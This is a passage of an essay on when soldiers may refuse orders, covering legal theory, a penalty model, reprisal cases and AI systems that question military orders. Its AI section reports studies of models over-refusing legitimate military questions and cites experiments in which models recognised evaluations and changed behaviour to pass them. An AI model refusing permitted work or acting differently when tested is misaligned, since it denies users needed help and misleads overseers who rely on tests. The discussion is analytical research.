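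David Estlund offers another defense of obedience in "On Following Orders in an Unjust War" (2007). He begins with a jailer who must carry out the sentence of a fair court even if he privately believes that the jury got it wrong. The jailer may be right, but the system works better, and treats people more justly, if jailers don't retry cases. Estlund then argues that a political process can have the same kind of authority over war, provided that it is democratic and makes a serious effort to find out whether the war is just. If such a process approves an unjust war by honest mistake, the soldier ought to obey. If the leaders did not care whether the war was just, or the mistake was too gross to be honest, the argument does not justify her obedience.

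The comparison is flawed because the prisoner had a hearing in a court of his own community, where he could call witnesses. The people the sergeant is about to shell had no vote in her country's parliament and no one to argue their case there. It is hard to see how a procedure that gave them no hearing could give anyone permission to kill them, however carefully parliament weighed the evidence. Estlund's argument better explains what soldiers owe their fellow citizens than what they owe the enemy.

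Estlund's conditions are also demanding. Watada's complaint was largely that the government had misled the public and Congress. If it had, the process was not sound, and Estlund's argument would not have required him to deploy. Judging whether a government reached its decision honestly is about as hard for a soldier as judging whether the war is just, which she was supposed to leave to others. It is easier in one respect, because whether a legislature voted and whether inspectors had finished their work are matters of public record, while the justice of a war may stay in dispute for decades.

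### A legal right to refuse an unlawful war

The philosophers ask what a soldier ought to do, but Nohle, a legal adviser at the IHL Centre, asks in *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) what the law should let her do. International and constitutional law limit when a government may use force. A president may not launch a war of aggression, and some military action needs the approval of other institutions. But a soldier who challenges an order can rely on only some of the rules, mainly those that protect human dignity, such as the ban on killing prisoners. Nohle suggests that she could have to join an invasion of Greenland, although it would violate both international and constitutional law.

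Her remedy is a right, enforceable in court, to refuse any order that a soldier honestly and reasonably believes exceeds the legal powers of the person giving it. Soldiers would have no duty to refuse, so one who obeyed would commit no new offence. The right differs from selective objection because the soldier would appeal to public law instead of conscience. This partly answers the worry in *Gillette*, because two soldiers with the same legal complaint should get the same answer.

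Nohle expects objections about discipline and civilian control. On discipline, she replies that an effective army is valuable only while the government uses it lawfully, and that research shows soldiers fight mainly for their comrades and tend to obey too readily. On civilian control, she replies that the people set the legal limits, so a soldier who enforces them serves democratic control. She also draws on the debate about autonomous weapons, in which Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert, worried that robots could not tell a legal order from an illegal one. She argues that if human judgement is worth keeping for that reason, the law should allow soldiers to use it.

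The first objection to Nohle's rule concerns who decides whether a war is illegal. Everyone accepts that the limits bind the president, but people disagree about whether a given operation breaks them, and in the hard cases there are good lawyers on both sides. A *reasonable* belief that a war is illegal is therefore easy to form. American and British officials argued in 2003 that earlier Security Council resolutions authorised the invasion of Iraq, and the German judges rejected every step of the argument. Under Nohle's rule many American soldiers could probably have refused to go, and so could many soldiers in some future operation that most people now consider justified. Barak's point also applies, since units that dislike a president for other reasons could use the same right if they found a lawyer to support their claim.

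Her evidence about obedience doesn't settle this. If soldiers are so reluctant to disobey that a right to refuse a particular war would hardly disturb the army, it would hardly restrain a president either. If enough soldiers used the right to stop an invasion, they could also stop a lawful deployment, and an ally waiting for help couldn't be sure they would come.

Courts are the larger obstacle. As Michael New and Captain Nathan Smith found, American judges avoid such questions, and a right to disobey protects nobody if courts won't enforce it. Nohle wants courts to take these cases, but if they did, one soldier like Smith could deploy, sue and get a ruling for everyone, without any unit refusing to move. Her proposal therefore depends mostly on judges being willing to rule, and a right to disobey adds less than it first appears to.

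A right to refuse a particular war is useful when the harm would happen before a court could rule, as in a surprise attack on a peaceful neighbour. A narrower version might keep that benefit with fewer drawbacks. A soldier who raises a reasonable legal objection to a new war could have a right to other duties until a court decides, but would lose that protection by refusing those duties too. American commanders are already supposed to find suitable work for soldiers applying for objector status. Watada might have accepted such an arrangement in 2006, depending on where the duties were. The invasion could still go ahead with soldiers who had no objection, so the rule would protect the neighbour less than Nohle hopes.

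## What personal liability and career risk do

Ehren Watada risked prison by refusing to go to Iraq, and the navy nurse at Guantanamo spent nearly two years away from patients. Personal risk can make dissent more persuasive, because a superior who might ignore a complaint made without risk has to wonder why someone would endanger a career to object. Economists call this costly signalling. But the same risk also keeps many people with well-founded doubts quiet.

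### Two ways to be punished

A court can punish the mortar sergeant for refusing an order to fire if the order was lawful, and for obeying it if it was manifestly unlawful. Thomas (2026), writing for the American news site Newsmax, describes a Veterans For Peace billboard near the San Diego naval base that told troops to "refuse illegal orders". The group promises to support soldiers who refuse, but those soldiers would still have to serve any sentence themselves.

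A soldier is more likely to be punished for refusing an unlawful order to kill than for obeying it. Her superior sees the refusal and has every reason to report it. The people present at an unlawful killing often all have reasons to keep quiet, and other witnesses may be dead or live in a country investigators cannot reach. The expected penalty for obeying may therefore be smaller, even though murder carries a far longer sentence than disobedience. For example, a 1% chance of twenty years in prison is a shorter expected sentence than a 50% chance of six months.

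### A simple model

Let p be the chance, in the sergeant's view, that the order is unlawful. Let A be the penalty she can expect for obeying an unlawful order, and B the penalty she can expect for refusing a lawful one. Each is the severity of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Her overall expected penalty is pA if she obeys and (1 − p)B if she refuses, so refusing has the lower expected penalty when p is greater than B/(A + B).

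If A is 1 and B is 4, the threshold is 0.8, so she should refuse only if she is more than 80% sure that the order is unlawful. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured A or B. Only the ratio of the two penalties affects the threshold, which would be 0.5 if they were equal.

Suppose she can object first and obey if the captain insists. Objecting carries a loss of 0.1, perhaps from a less favorable appraisal, and has a 50% chance of getting an unlawful order corrected. Her expected loss is then 0.1 + 0.5p, which is lower than the loss from either obeying or refusing when p is between 0.2 and about 0.87. This is a good reason for armies to offer soldiers something milder than refusal.

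The model includes only the consequences for the sergeant herself. Suppose she is 80% sure that the order to shell the farmhouse is unlawful, objects, and hears the captain repeat it. Because he would have withdrawn an unlawful order half the time, she should now put the chance at about two-thirds. Firing still carries the least expected harm to her, although there are probably civilians in the house. If she would find it unbearable to have killed them, she should add that to A, which makes her refuse much earlier. If she fears her comrades' contempt, she should add that to B.

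The model also makes refusal look safer than it is, because it assumes that a soldier loses nothing by refusing an order that really was unlawful. No court convicted the Guantanamo nurse, but he still lost his work with patients. If the sergeant could only obey or refuse, and refusing an unlawful order meant a loss of 0.5 for her, the threshold would rise from 0.8 to 0.89. If she lost as much by refusing an unlawful order as by obeying it, refusing would never be the better choice.

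An American soldier who objects may also create evidence that she knew the order was unlawful. If that raises her expected penalty for obeying it from 1 to 1.5, objecting is the best choice only between 0.4 and about 0.82. She would fare better on this point under the German rule on doubts.

### Weak prosecution of war crimes

If courts seldom punish war crimes, A falls. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

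| Expected penalty for obeying an unlawful order (A) | Obey without objecting | Object, then obey if the superior insists | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.87 | above 0.87 |
| 0.5 | p below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| 0.2 | p below 0.95 | never | above 0.95 |

In the last row, weak prosecution removes the reason to object as well as most of the reason to refuse. A soldier who expects no punishment for firing gains nothing for herself by objecting and annoying her captain. The law lowers A further by excusing soldiers whose orders were not manifestly unlawful, so the sergeant has least to fear from obeying in the doubtful cases where a question would do the most good.

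A soldier's risk of being punished for a war crime is probably low in practice. In 2024 journalists at the *New Yorker* published a database of 781 possible war crimes that the American military had investigated since 2001. Investigators dismissed at least 65% of them because they did not believe a crime had occurred. They found wrongdoing in 151 cases, but only 130 of the 572 suspects in those cases were convicted. Fewer than one in five suspects went into confinement, and the median sentence was eight months. Some of the dismissed allegations were no doubt false, but the database also leaves out crimes that nobody reported.

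Convictions may not last either. A court-martial sentenced Lieutenant Calley to life for My Lai, but after reductions and the president's intervention he served about three and a half years, mostly in his own quarters. The men convicted over Kafr Qasim were all free by early 1960. In 2019 President Trump pardoned Clint Lorance, a lieutenant serving nineteen years for a shooting in which his soldiers killed two Afghan men on his orders. Members of his platoon had testified against him, and soldiers who watched the case may conclude that testifying has become riskier.

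One American reform may raise A. Since December 2023, independent military prosecutors, instead of commanders, have decided whether to try soldiers for murder.

### What the cost of objecting does

If the sergeant faces a penalty of 0.1 for objecting, she objects only when she thinks the chance that the order is unlawful is above 0.2. A captain who understands this can infer from her objection that she puts the chance above that level, even if he cannot check her reasons. Without a penalty, she would gain by objecting to every order with any chance of being unlawful, and he would soon stop listening. A small penalty therefore deters frivolous objections and makes the remaining ones believable.

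A higher penalty for objecting would make each objection more informative, but he would hear fewer of them. At 0.3, he could infer from an objection that she put the chance above 0.6, but he would never hear from a sergeant who put it at 0.5, and he would surely want to. At 0.4, which is only a tenth of the penalty for refusing a lawful order, she would never object, so even a superior who isn't harsh could silence her.

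Personal risk also makes an objection more credible only when the superior cannot check the claim. If the sergeant reports children in the yard, the captain can look at the drone picture, so her report is just as useful if she risked nothing by making it. Aircrews accordingly try to make challenges as easy and safe for the speaker as possible. Taking a risk adds more credibility to judgements that nobody can verify quickly, such as a general's prediction that a plan will fail, but even then the superior may ignore the warning. Captain Jones told his superiors that he would give up flying rather than fly with Holland again, and they let Holland keep flying.

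A dissenter's willingness to risk punishment also does not show that he is right. The German petty officer who refused COVID-19 vaccination knew what he was risking, but his plea of conscience failed. His squadron commander gave him the first order by telephone on 13 December 2021, and he refused. He received a disciplinary fine on 16 December, and the next day the commander handed him a written order with a deadline of 20 December and a warning that another refusal could end his service. He refused again, although he had a good record and could have expected promotion.

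A local court fined the soldier for refusing to obey, but a higher court set the judgment aside because nobody had examined whether he had misunderstood the order's binding force, and the criminal case ended in 2023 without a conviction. The disciplinary case continued, and on 13 March 2025 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht upheld his removal from the service. The court took demotion as the usual starting point for refusing this order, but he had persisted after a fine, he was himself a superior, and in a letter he had accused his commander of taking part in a criminal experiment and threatened him with a war-crimes court. He also would not confirm that he would obey an order to fire in battle.

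On a signalling view, his persistence made his objection more credible. The judges accepted that he acted out of conviction and treated that as a reason for a heavier penalty, because it meant he would obey only orders he agreed with. He was wrong on the substance, since the same court had upheld the vaccination requirement in July 2022. The defence ministry reduced the requirement to a recommendation in 2024, but the judges looked only at the law as it stood in December 2021. The American armed forces discharged more than 8,000 soldiers for refusing the vaccine, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to offer them reinstatement with back pay, which none of them could have counted on when they refused.

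### Obedience without punishment

Stanley Milgram's experiments suggest that fear of punishment is not the main reason people obey. His volunteers had almost nothing to lose, because he told them that the payment was theirs just for coming to the laboratory, yet in the version mentioned earlier most of them went to the highest shock. His variations suggest other causes. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed to the end. When two other apparent volunteers refused first, only 4 of 40 did.

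Later researchers have mostly stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. They chose that point because most of Milgram's volunteers who passed it went all the way. Jerry Burger found in 2009 that 70% of his American participants were willing to continue past it, compared with about 82% in Milgram's version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues found in 2017 that 90% of 80 participants went to the end of a shorter scale. But seeing another person refuse made little difference in Burger's study, so Milgram's encouraging finding that people obeyed less after seeing others refuse is less secure than his overall result.

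The psychologist Gina Perry went through Milgram's archive and found that many volunteers in his original experiments doubted that the shocks were real. In 2020 she and her colleagues reported that those who believed they were real were more likely to stop. Milgram's figures may therefore overstate how many people would knowingly hurt someone on instruction.

In a more realistic test, run in hospitals by Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966), an unknown doctor telephoned 22 nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to do it before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the study with a drug the nurses knew and colleagues they could consult, and 16 of 18 did not comply. These nurses could tell that the dose was too high and could ask someone about it at little risk to themselves.

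The best evidence on liability comes from Utrecht, where in the 1980s Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers told participants to unsettle a job applicant with hostile remarks during a test, so that he failed it and lost the job. About nine in ten made all the remarks. When the researchers made participants legally liable for the harm, only about a third did. This supports the model, in which people weigh A, although the participants were civilians who could leave and faced no penalty for refusing. A credible threat of prosecution for obeying probably does more to make people stop and think than a promise that they may refuse.

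### Reprisals and their legal limits

In the American armed forces, the Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988 forbids superiors to stop soldiers from writing to Congress or an inspector general. It also forbids them to take an unfavourable personnel action, such as a bad appraisal or a transfer, against a soldier for reporting a violation of law through the proper channels. Since 2019 retaliation has also been an offence under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, punishable by up to three years' confinement.

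When a soldier complains of a reprisal, inspectors ask whether she made a protected report, whether the superior knew about it, whether he then acted against her, and whether he would have done the same without the report. The last question is the hardest for her because a superior can usually find a reason for a lukewarm appraisal. An appraisal that is merely good instead of excellent can end a career. The act protects her for reporting an order, but not for then refusing it.

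The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2015 that investigations of reprisal complaints closed in the previous two fiscal years had taken an average of 526 days, though the Pentagon's limit was 180. Inspectors dismiss most complaints early and uphold few of the rest. This may be because the complaints are weak or because reprisals are hard to prove, and the figures don't show which.

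Surveys reveal some retaliation that complaints miss. In a 2014 survey by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, 52% of American servicewomen who had reported a sexual assault said they had experienced social or professional retaliation. The figure reflects the women's perceptions, and reporting an assault is different from questioning an order. But much of the retaliation was social, and inspectors cannot order soldiers to be friendly to someone who has made a report.

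### People who reported abuses

Specialist Joseph Darby gave army investigators the photographs from Abu Ghraib in January 2004 on the understanding that they would keep his name secret. That May the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, praised him by name at a televised hearing while Darby was still in Iraq. Despite this official approval, some of his neighbours in Maryland treated him as a traitor, and the army advised him not to go home.

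Sergeant Samuel Provance, a military intelligence soldier at the same prison, told journalists what he knew after his superiors ordered him not to. The army revoked his clearance and demoted him. His case is harder than Darby's, because an order not to talk to the press about an investigation may well be lawful even if it covers up a crime. The 1988 act would have protected Provance if he had gone to Congress, though he had already spoken to investigators and thought they were not interested in senior officers.

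Hugh Thompson, the pilot who intervened at My Lai, received death threats, and a senior congressman said that if anyone was punished, it should be Thompson. In 1998, thirty years after the massacre, the army gave him its medal for heroism outside combat with the enemy. In Australia, David McBride, a former army lawyer, gave journalists secret documents that they used to report alleged unlawful killings in Afghanistan. In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years and eight months in prison. McBride had partly wanted to show that the army was investigating its special forces too eagerly, but soldiers deciding whether to speak are still likely to remember that he was imprisoned before any Australian soldier had been convicted of those killings.

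These famous cases may mislead soldiers about the average risk, because people who were thanked for reporting abuses seldom make the news. But soldiers act on the risk they perceive, so a few well-known punishments can discourage objections throughout an army.

### The lawyers, the video and Senator Kelly

In the United States, the perceived risk of objecting probably rose in 2025. On 21 February, the night the president dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Hegseth announced that he was replacing the senior lawyers of the army and the air force. He did not accuse them of giving any particular bad advice, which may have made other military lawyers more cautious, just as unexplained retirements make generals more cautious. If that caution cut the chance that an objection gets an unlawful order corrected from a half to a quarter, the model's threshold for objecting would rise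 from 0.2 to 0.4. Whether their advice has changed that much is unknown.

On 18 November 2025, Senator Mark Kelly and five other Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence services, published a video addressed to serving troops. Kelly said, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." He stated the law correctly, but the lawmakers named no order they thought illegal and did not explain what happens to a soldier who guesses wrong. They told troops "we have your back", but a court-martial would not take that promise into account. President Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!"

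The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026) describes what the Pentagon did next. On 24 November it announced a review that might lead to Kelly's recall to active duty for a court-martial. On 5 January 2026 Hegseth censured him for a "sustained pattern" of statements that called lawful operations illegal and counselled troops to refuse orders. Hegseth also opened proceedings to reduce Kelly's retired rank, and with it his pension, and warned him of possible prosecution if he continued. Kelly could not appeal against the censure. He still draws retirement pay from the navy. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from downgrading Sen. Mark Kelly's military rank, pay* (2026) reports that the Pentagon took no action against the other five lawmakers because they do not draw such pay.

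Kelly sued on 12 January. Prosecutors then tried to charge all six under a law against counselling insubordination in the armed forces, and on 10 February a grand jury declined to indict them. Two days later Judge Richard Leon, a nominee of the Republican president George W. Bush, blocked the censure and the rank proceedings until the case is decided. He found that Kelly was likely to win his claim that the Pentagon had violated his freedom of speech, because no court had ever applied the limits on serving soldiers' speech to retired ones. Rizzo's *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message* reports that Leon also warned that the case could chill the speech of millions of retirees.

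The government argued that Kelly should first use the navy's procedure for correcting records. Courts normally require this of soldiers, but Leon excused Kelly, partly because the final decision would have rested with the navy secretary and, by the government's account, with Hegseth, who had issued the censure. Most soldiers who complain of reprisals face a milder version of this problem, because the institution they accuse also judges the complaint, and they seldom get a federal judge to step in within a month.

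The government appealed. In its brief, quoted by News From The States, it concedes that retired officers may have greater speech rights than serving ones in some respects, but calls the ruling a threat to military discipline. At the hearing on 7 May 2026, its lawyer argued that the Constitution does not protect officers, even retired ones, who urge disobedience to lawful orders, and that the censure rested on a pattern of conduct, not one sentence. The judges seemed unconvinced. One of them, Florence Pan, called the right to disobey illegal orders "a textbook example – taught at West Point and the Naval Academy", according to The Spokesman-Review's *US appeals court weighs Pentagon bid to punish Senator Mark Kelly*. In mid-September the appeal was still undecided and the injunction still in force, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech*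 (2026).

The government's argument has some force because retired officers can be recalled, troops listen to them, and a soldier who refused a lawful order because a senator had called it illegal would bear the penalty alone. But Hegseth censured Kelly for calling operations illegal when their legality is seriously disputed, and he treated his own view that they were lawful as settled.

A victory for Kelly would do little for people still in uniform. Christopher Burne, formerly the air force's top lawyer, points out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* that serving officers may not speak contemptuously of the president or others in their chain of command. Kelly also had a Senate seat and lawyers, advantages that a sergeant lacks, and States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* records that 41 former military leaders and a veterans' group filed a brief in his support.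 A sergeant who followed the case would learn that the Pentagon may pursue a well-known critic for repeating what her own instructors taught her, and that Kelly needed a federal court to stop it.

The officials behind the reprisal have so far suffered little for it. Murray (2026) reports in *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on* that in November 2026 the House of Representatives shelved a Republican-led attempt to impeach Hegseth over allegations that included retaliation against Kelly. If Kelly wins his case, the main consequence for Hegseth will be having to leave Kelly's rank and pension alone.

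## Forms of dissent that machines can perform

A machine subordinate is an AI system that carries out tasks from a military superior with some freedom of method. It has no rank, pension or security clearance to lose, so the reprisals that keep soldiers quiet would not stop it from raising a doubt. Whether it questions an order depends on how its designers build it and on whether its users can switch the questions off. Forms of dissent that only involve communication are the easiest to build, because they need only a check, a message and a rule for what happens next.

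Suppose the captain's mortars now aim and fire without a crew. An AI system takes his orders and watches the targets through a drone. When he orders it to fire on the farmhouse, the drone's heat camera shows five people in the yard, two of them the size of children.

### Questions, objections and confirmations

Before it fires, the system can read the target back to the captain, send him the picture and ask whether he knows about the people in the yard, while the mortars take aim. A machine never stands trial, whereas an American sergeant who asks such a question may lose the defence that he was following orders. But the exchange is evidence of what the captain knew, so he may prefer a system that asks less.

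A machine can also record an objection, with the time, the picture, the order and the captain's reply. This is better evidence than a sergeant's private notes if a copy is kept where the captain cannot edit it. But a sergeant's objection persuades partly because she risks something by making it. A machine risks nothing, so its objection can persuade only through the facts it contains, and "this may be unlawful" without a picture is nearly worthless. Obeying under protest is also more dangerous in a machine, because some sergeants who have objected will balk at the last moment, whereas a system instructed to log its objection and fire will do so every time.

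A system that warns twice and waits for an answer needs a rule for what to do if none comes. A copilot whose captain doesn't respond takes the controls because doing nothing could kill the crew. Holding fire is usually the safer choice for mortars aimed at a house, but not for a weapon that shoots down rockets over a camp. The designers also have to define an adequate answer, since pressing a button marked "confirm" doesn't show that the captain has considered the warning. The system could instead require him to address the fact in the warning, for example by saying who the people in the yard are and how he knows.

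Finally, the system can send the order and its objection to the battalion commander and wait for his confirmation, much as a German official goes to her superior's superior. The Austrian rule, under which an instruction lapses unless the superior repeats it in writing, would be even easier to program. A machine feels no embarrassment about going over the captain's head. The delay, however, may be too long for a platoon already crossing the field.

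### Tests before a robot accepts a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, programmed a small humanoid robot to reject some commands and explain why. They list five questions that a robot should settle before it accepts a command to do X:

1. Does it know how to do X?
2. Is it physically able to do X?
3. Can it do X right now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to do X for this person?
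5. Would X violate any principle it must respect?

A formal rule combines the last two questions: obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ). The robot α adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to achieve φ and not permitted to leave φ undone. The obligation comes from the speaker's role. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do ordinary things, but only an administrator can oblige it to pursue certain goals, which is a simple way to make a machine require an order from someone more senior. The robot is permitted to leave φ undone if φ is unsafe, meaning that it might harm anyone, including the robot.

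In the demonstration, a person tells the robot to walk forward when its sonar detects no ground ahead. The robot declines and gives that reason. When the person repeats the command, it answers that walking forward is unsafe. He then promises to catch it, and at the next command it walks. The exchange resembles a well-run cockpit challenge because the robot objects twice and the person's answer deals with the danger. But the robot accepts the promise without checking it, so a captain who falsely said that the farmhouse was empty could get past the same rule just as easily.

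The definition of "unsafe" would not work for a weapon, because every lawful attack might harm someone and the mortars would object to every order to fire. An army would have to replace that definition with the law of war, which is much harder to write as a rule about sonar readings.

### Reasons, overrides and liability

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) extends this into a life cycle for requests. The machine considers whether a request is feasible, safe, efficient and compatible with norms such as laws. If it refuses, it must give reasons that the user can dispute. The user may then attempt an override, a human decision that the machine must go ahead despite its objection, and the machine deliberates again. The override succeeds only if the user shows that they have the authority and agrees to assume liability, though who is actually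 responsible for the result is a separate problem.

Whether he can override depends on the machine's reason for refusing.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

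Surprisingly, a user can make the machine comply with an illegal order if he understands that he is breaking the law and accepts liability. A military superior cannot make a manifestly unlawful order binding by accepting the blame. In one of the paper's examples, a passenger forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn because he has to reach a hospital. An override is sensible there, and German military law similarly requires a driver to obey an order to cross a red light.

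No user can override a refusal under the entry on the environment, so that entry would protect the family in the farmhouse. But it would also block every lawful attack, so an army could not use the table as it stands. Nor would it cover crimes that put nobody in immediate danger. If a captain told the system to falsify a prisoner's medical record, it could refuse only because the order was illegal or unethical, and he could override that refusal. A military version should let a superior override objections to minor illegality but never objections to a manifestly unlawful order.

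*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses the guide dog as a model, because trainers teach it to disobey a command to step into traffic. A machine with this ability would track its standing goals, interpret the immediate command, infer the person's plan, check the plan against those goals, and then mediate by proposing an alternative, asking a question or refusing. Inferring the plan allows it to object earlier. A guide robot might find the next turn safe but recognise that the route ends at a dangerous crossing, and suggest another route at once. Likewise, a mortar system that received the fire plan the evening before could ask about the family then, when the captain has hours to find out.

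Mirsky recommends starting with fully cooperative settings, setting clear limits and keeping designers in ultimate control. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a machine's capacity to disobey. An enemy who learned that the mortars stop for child-sized shapes could put heated dummies beside his machine gun.

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard argue that the duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders applies to advanced AI systems, and they propose several independent checks, each of which settles one point. They would also have the machine reject a *lawful* order that shows a human flaw such as a desire for revenge. That is stricter than the rule for soldiers, who must obey a valid order even if the captain who gave it also has a grudge. A machine could reasonably report a suspected grudge to the battalion, but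 refusing the order on so little evidence seems a mistake.

### Can current models recognise an unlawful request?

Most research on this question concerns language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 requests for help breaking the 161 rules in the Red Cross study of customary law. One asked whether guards could flog prisoners in public to deter others. The eight models they tested refused between 89% (Mistral Large) and 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the requests.

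The explanations were less consistent. One OpenAI model, o3-mini, refused 99% of the requests but gave a reason for fewer than 8%. A superior can do little with a bare refusal, because he cannot see which fact or rule is at issue. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) also argue that a robot's wording matters when it rejects a command. Mavi and colleagues partly solved the problem by adding a standing instruction that listed prohibited acts, which raised the share of requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with an explanation from 25% to 98%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that newer models do better even without such an instruction. Their refusals are varied and give reasons, whereas most of GPT-4o's unexplained refusals used the same stock sentence.

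Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% on unlawful orders, but a machine that refuses everything would too. Claude answered only 66% of harmless requests without the instruction, and 94% with it.

These tests leave out most of what makes an unlawful order hard to recognise. The wording of the requests makes their illegality obvious, as in one for the best tactics for "terrorising the local population". The captain says only "six rounds on the farmhouse", which is a crime because of who is there. Each test was also a single message, so no superior repeated the order or pulled rank. When asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and launch missiles, some models objected but still supplied part of the code, which amounts to obeying under protest.

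Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, add that static tests reveal little about military work under time pressure, where operators may rely on a system too much. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target. A model may also behave lawfully only during tests. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites experiments in which capable models recognised an evaluation and adjusted their behaviour to pass it, and regards the result on the 322 requests as encouraging but fragile.

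*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real orders. It gave nine models 136 scenarios built from conflicts since 1945 and asked for a course of action. The legal problem is part of the situation, such as a military target next to a protected building, and nobody explicitly requests a crime. The leading commercial models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly stayed within the law, but small models designed for field equipment broke it in up to nearly 70% of cases. A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to whether its plans were legal. Models made fewer inadvertent violations when they reasoned step by step before answering. The small models' results are a problem for the mortars, because a system that must work when the enemy jams its radio would probably have to run a small model on board.

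Knowledge of the rules seems to be less of a problem. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test on military law and rules of engagement, twenty models averaged between 81% and 95% correct. None refused more than 1.7% of the questions, but the refusals were concentrated on serious matters such as when soldiers may open fire. Models refused far more often in other tests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) used legitimate military questions written by Army and special forces veterans, and some models refused as many as 98% of them.

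A model may also recognise a problem without acting on it. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), models refused 75% of requests for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. In more than half of those refusals, the model had discussed why the rule might not deserve compliance. The rules were mostly civilian, such as those set by landlords, so this is only indirect evidence about orders. But a designer who finds the right legal doubt in a system's reasoning should still check what the system then does.

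### Five hundred false alarms

Even a system that rarely makes mistakes would object mostly to lawful orders, because most orders are lawful. Suppose a brigade's machines receive 10,000 orders, 10 of them unlawful, and the system flags 98% of the unlawful orders and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed about that well on written requests when given an extra instruction. The system would flag about 10 unlawful orders and 500 lawful ones.

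| | Unlawful orders | Lawful orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.8 | 499.5 | 509.3 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 9,490.5 | 9,490.7 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

About 509 objections therefore contain about 10 correct ones, or fewer than 2%.

If the system refuses whenever it flags an order, it blocks 500 lawful orders to stop 10 unlawful ones. This is worthwhile only if carrying out an unlawful order does, on average, more than about 50 times as much harm as blocking a lawful one. That may be true when the lawful order is to move some crates, but it is much less likely when a platoon is waiting for covering fire.

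If the system asks a question instead, 500 lawful orders are each delayed by perhaps half a minute, and somebody looks again at nearly all the unlawful ones. Superiors will not withdraw all of those, and if they correct half, about five still go ahead. The system therefore needs a second, much stricter threshold for refusing. If it could refuse five of the ten unlawful orders while wrongly refusing only one lawful order in 10,000, it would refuse about six orders, five of them rightly. Nobody has shown that a system can do this in combat, but these error rates are why a good design would question orders far more often than it refused them.

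The share of correct objections also depends on who is giving the orders. If a captain gave 10,000 orders and one in ten was unlawful, the same system would flag 980 unlawful orders and 450 lawful ones, so about two-thirds of its objections would be right. A headquarters that sees one captain's orders flagged far more often than 5% of the time has good reason to investigate him, even if it cannot tell which objections are correct.

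Telling the system to be more careful may not help much. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that standing instructions mainly change how readily a model refuses, and do less to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Mavi and colleagues got better results with their list of prohibited acts, perhaps because their unlawful requests were so obvious. A second check with the same error rates would help more. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, it would cut the wrong objections from 500 to 25 and still leave 9.6 correct ones. But two programs that look at the same blurred drone picture will often make the same mistake, which is also a weakness of Grimal and Pollard's scheme.

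A machine that questions orders too often may teach officers to confirm them without thinking. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credits AI systems with producing about 1,000 targets a day in Iran. If each led to one order, an officer would get about 51 questions a day, 50 of them needless. He would have time to answer them, but he would soon learn that "confirm" is almost always right, and might press it just as quickly when the question was about the family in the yard. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues found a similar effect in 2015 when they filmed nurses at a children's hospital. The nurses responded more slowly to monitor alarms after a run of alarms that had needed no action. Mirsky also notes that people find frequent questions intrusive. Slavkovik and colleagues want machines to consider refusing only when something about a command gives them reason to.

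The system should therefore first look for the answer on its own, for instance by sending the drone round the other side of the house. It should interrupt the captain only if his reply could change what it does and a mistake would be hard to undo.

### The Thompson drone

A machine could also challenge soldiers who do not command it. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a drone over a future My Lai that, like the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson, would recognise that the people in the village are unarmed and tell the soldiers so, by text or voice. They call it the Thompson drone, and stress that it was not yet possible when they wrote.

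Probasco and Jang distinguish three roles for such a system. A tool does a narrow job, such as filming the village. A coach weighs goals against each other and gives advice that soldiers can ignore. An enforcer leaves them no choice, for example by threatening to shoot, as Thompson was prepared to do. A drone would fall between coach and enforcer if it recorded the commander's decision to ignore its warning and reported him to a higher headquarters. Probasco and Jang do not recommend any of these, but want commanders to think about the choice before the technology arrives.

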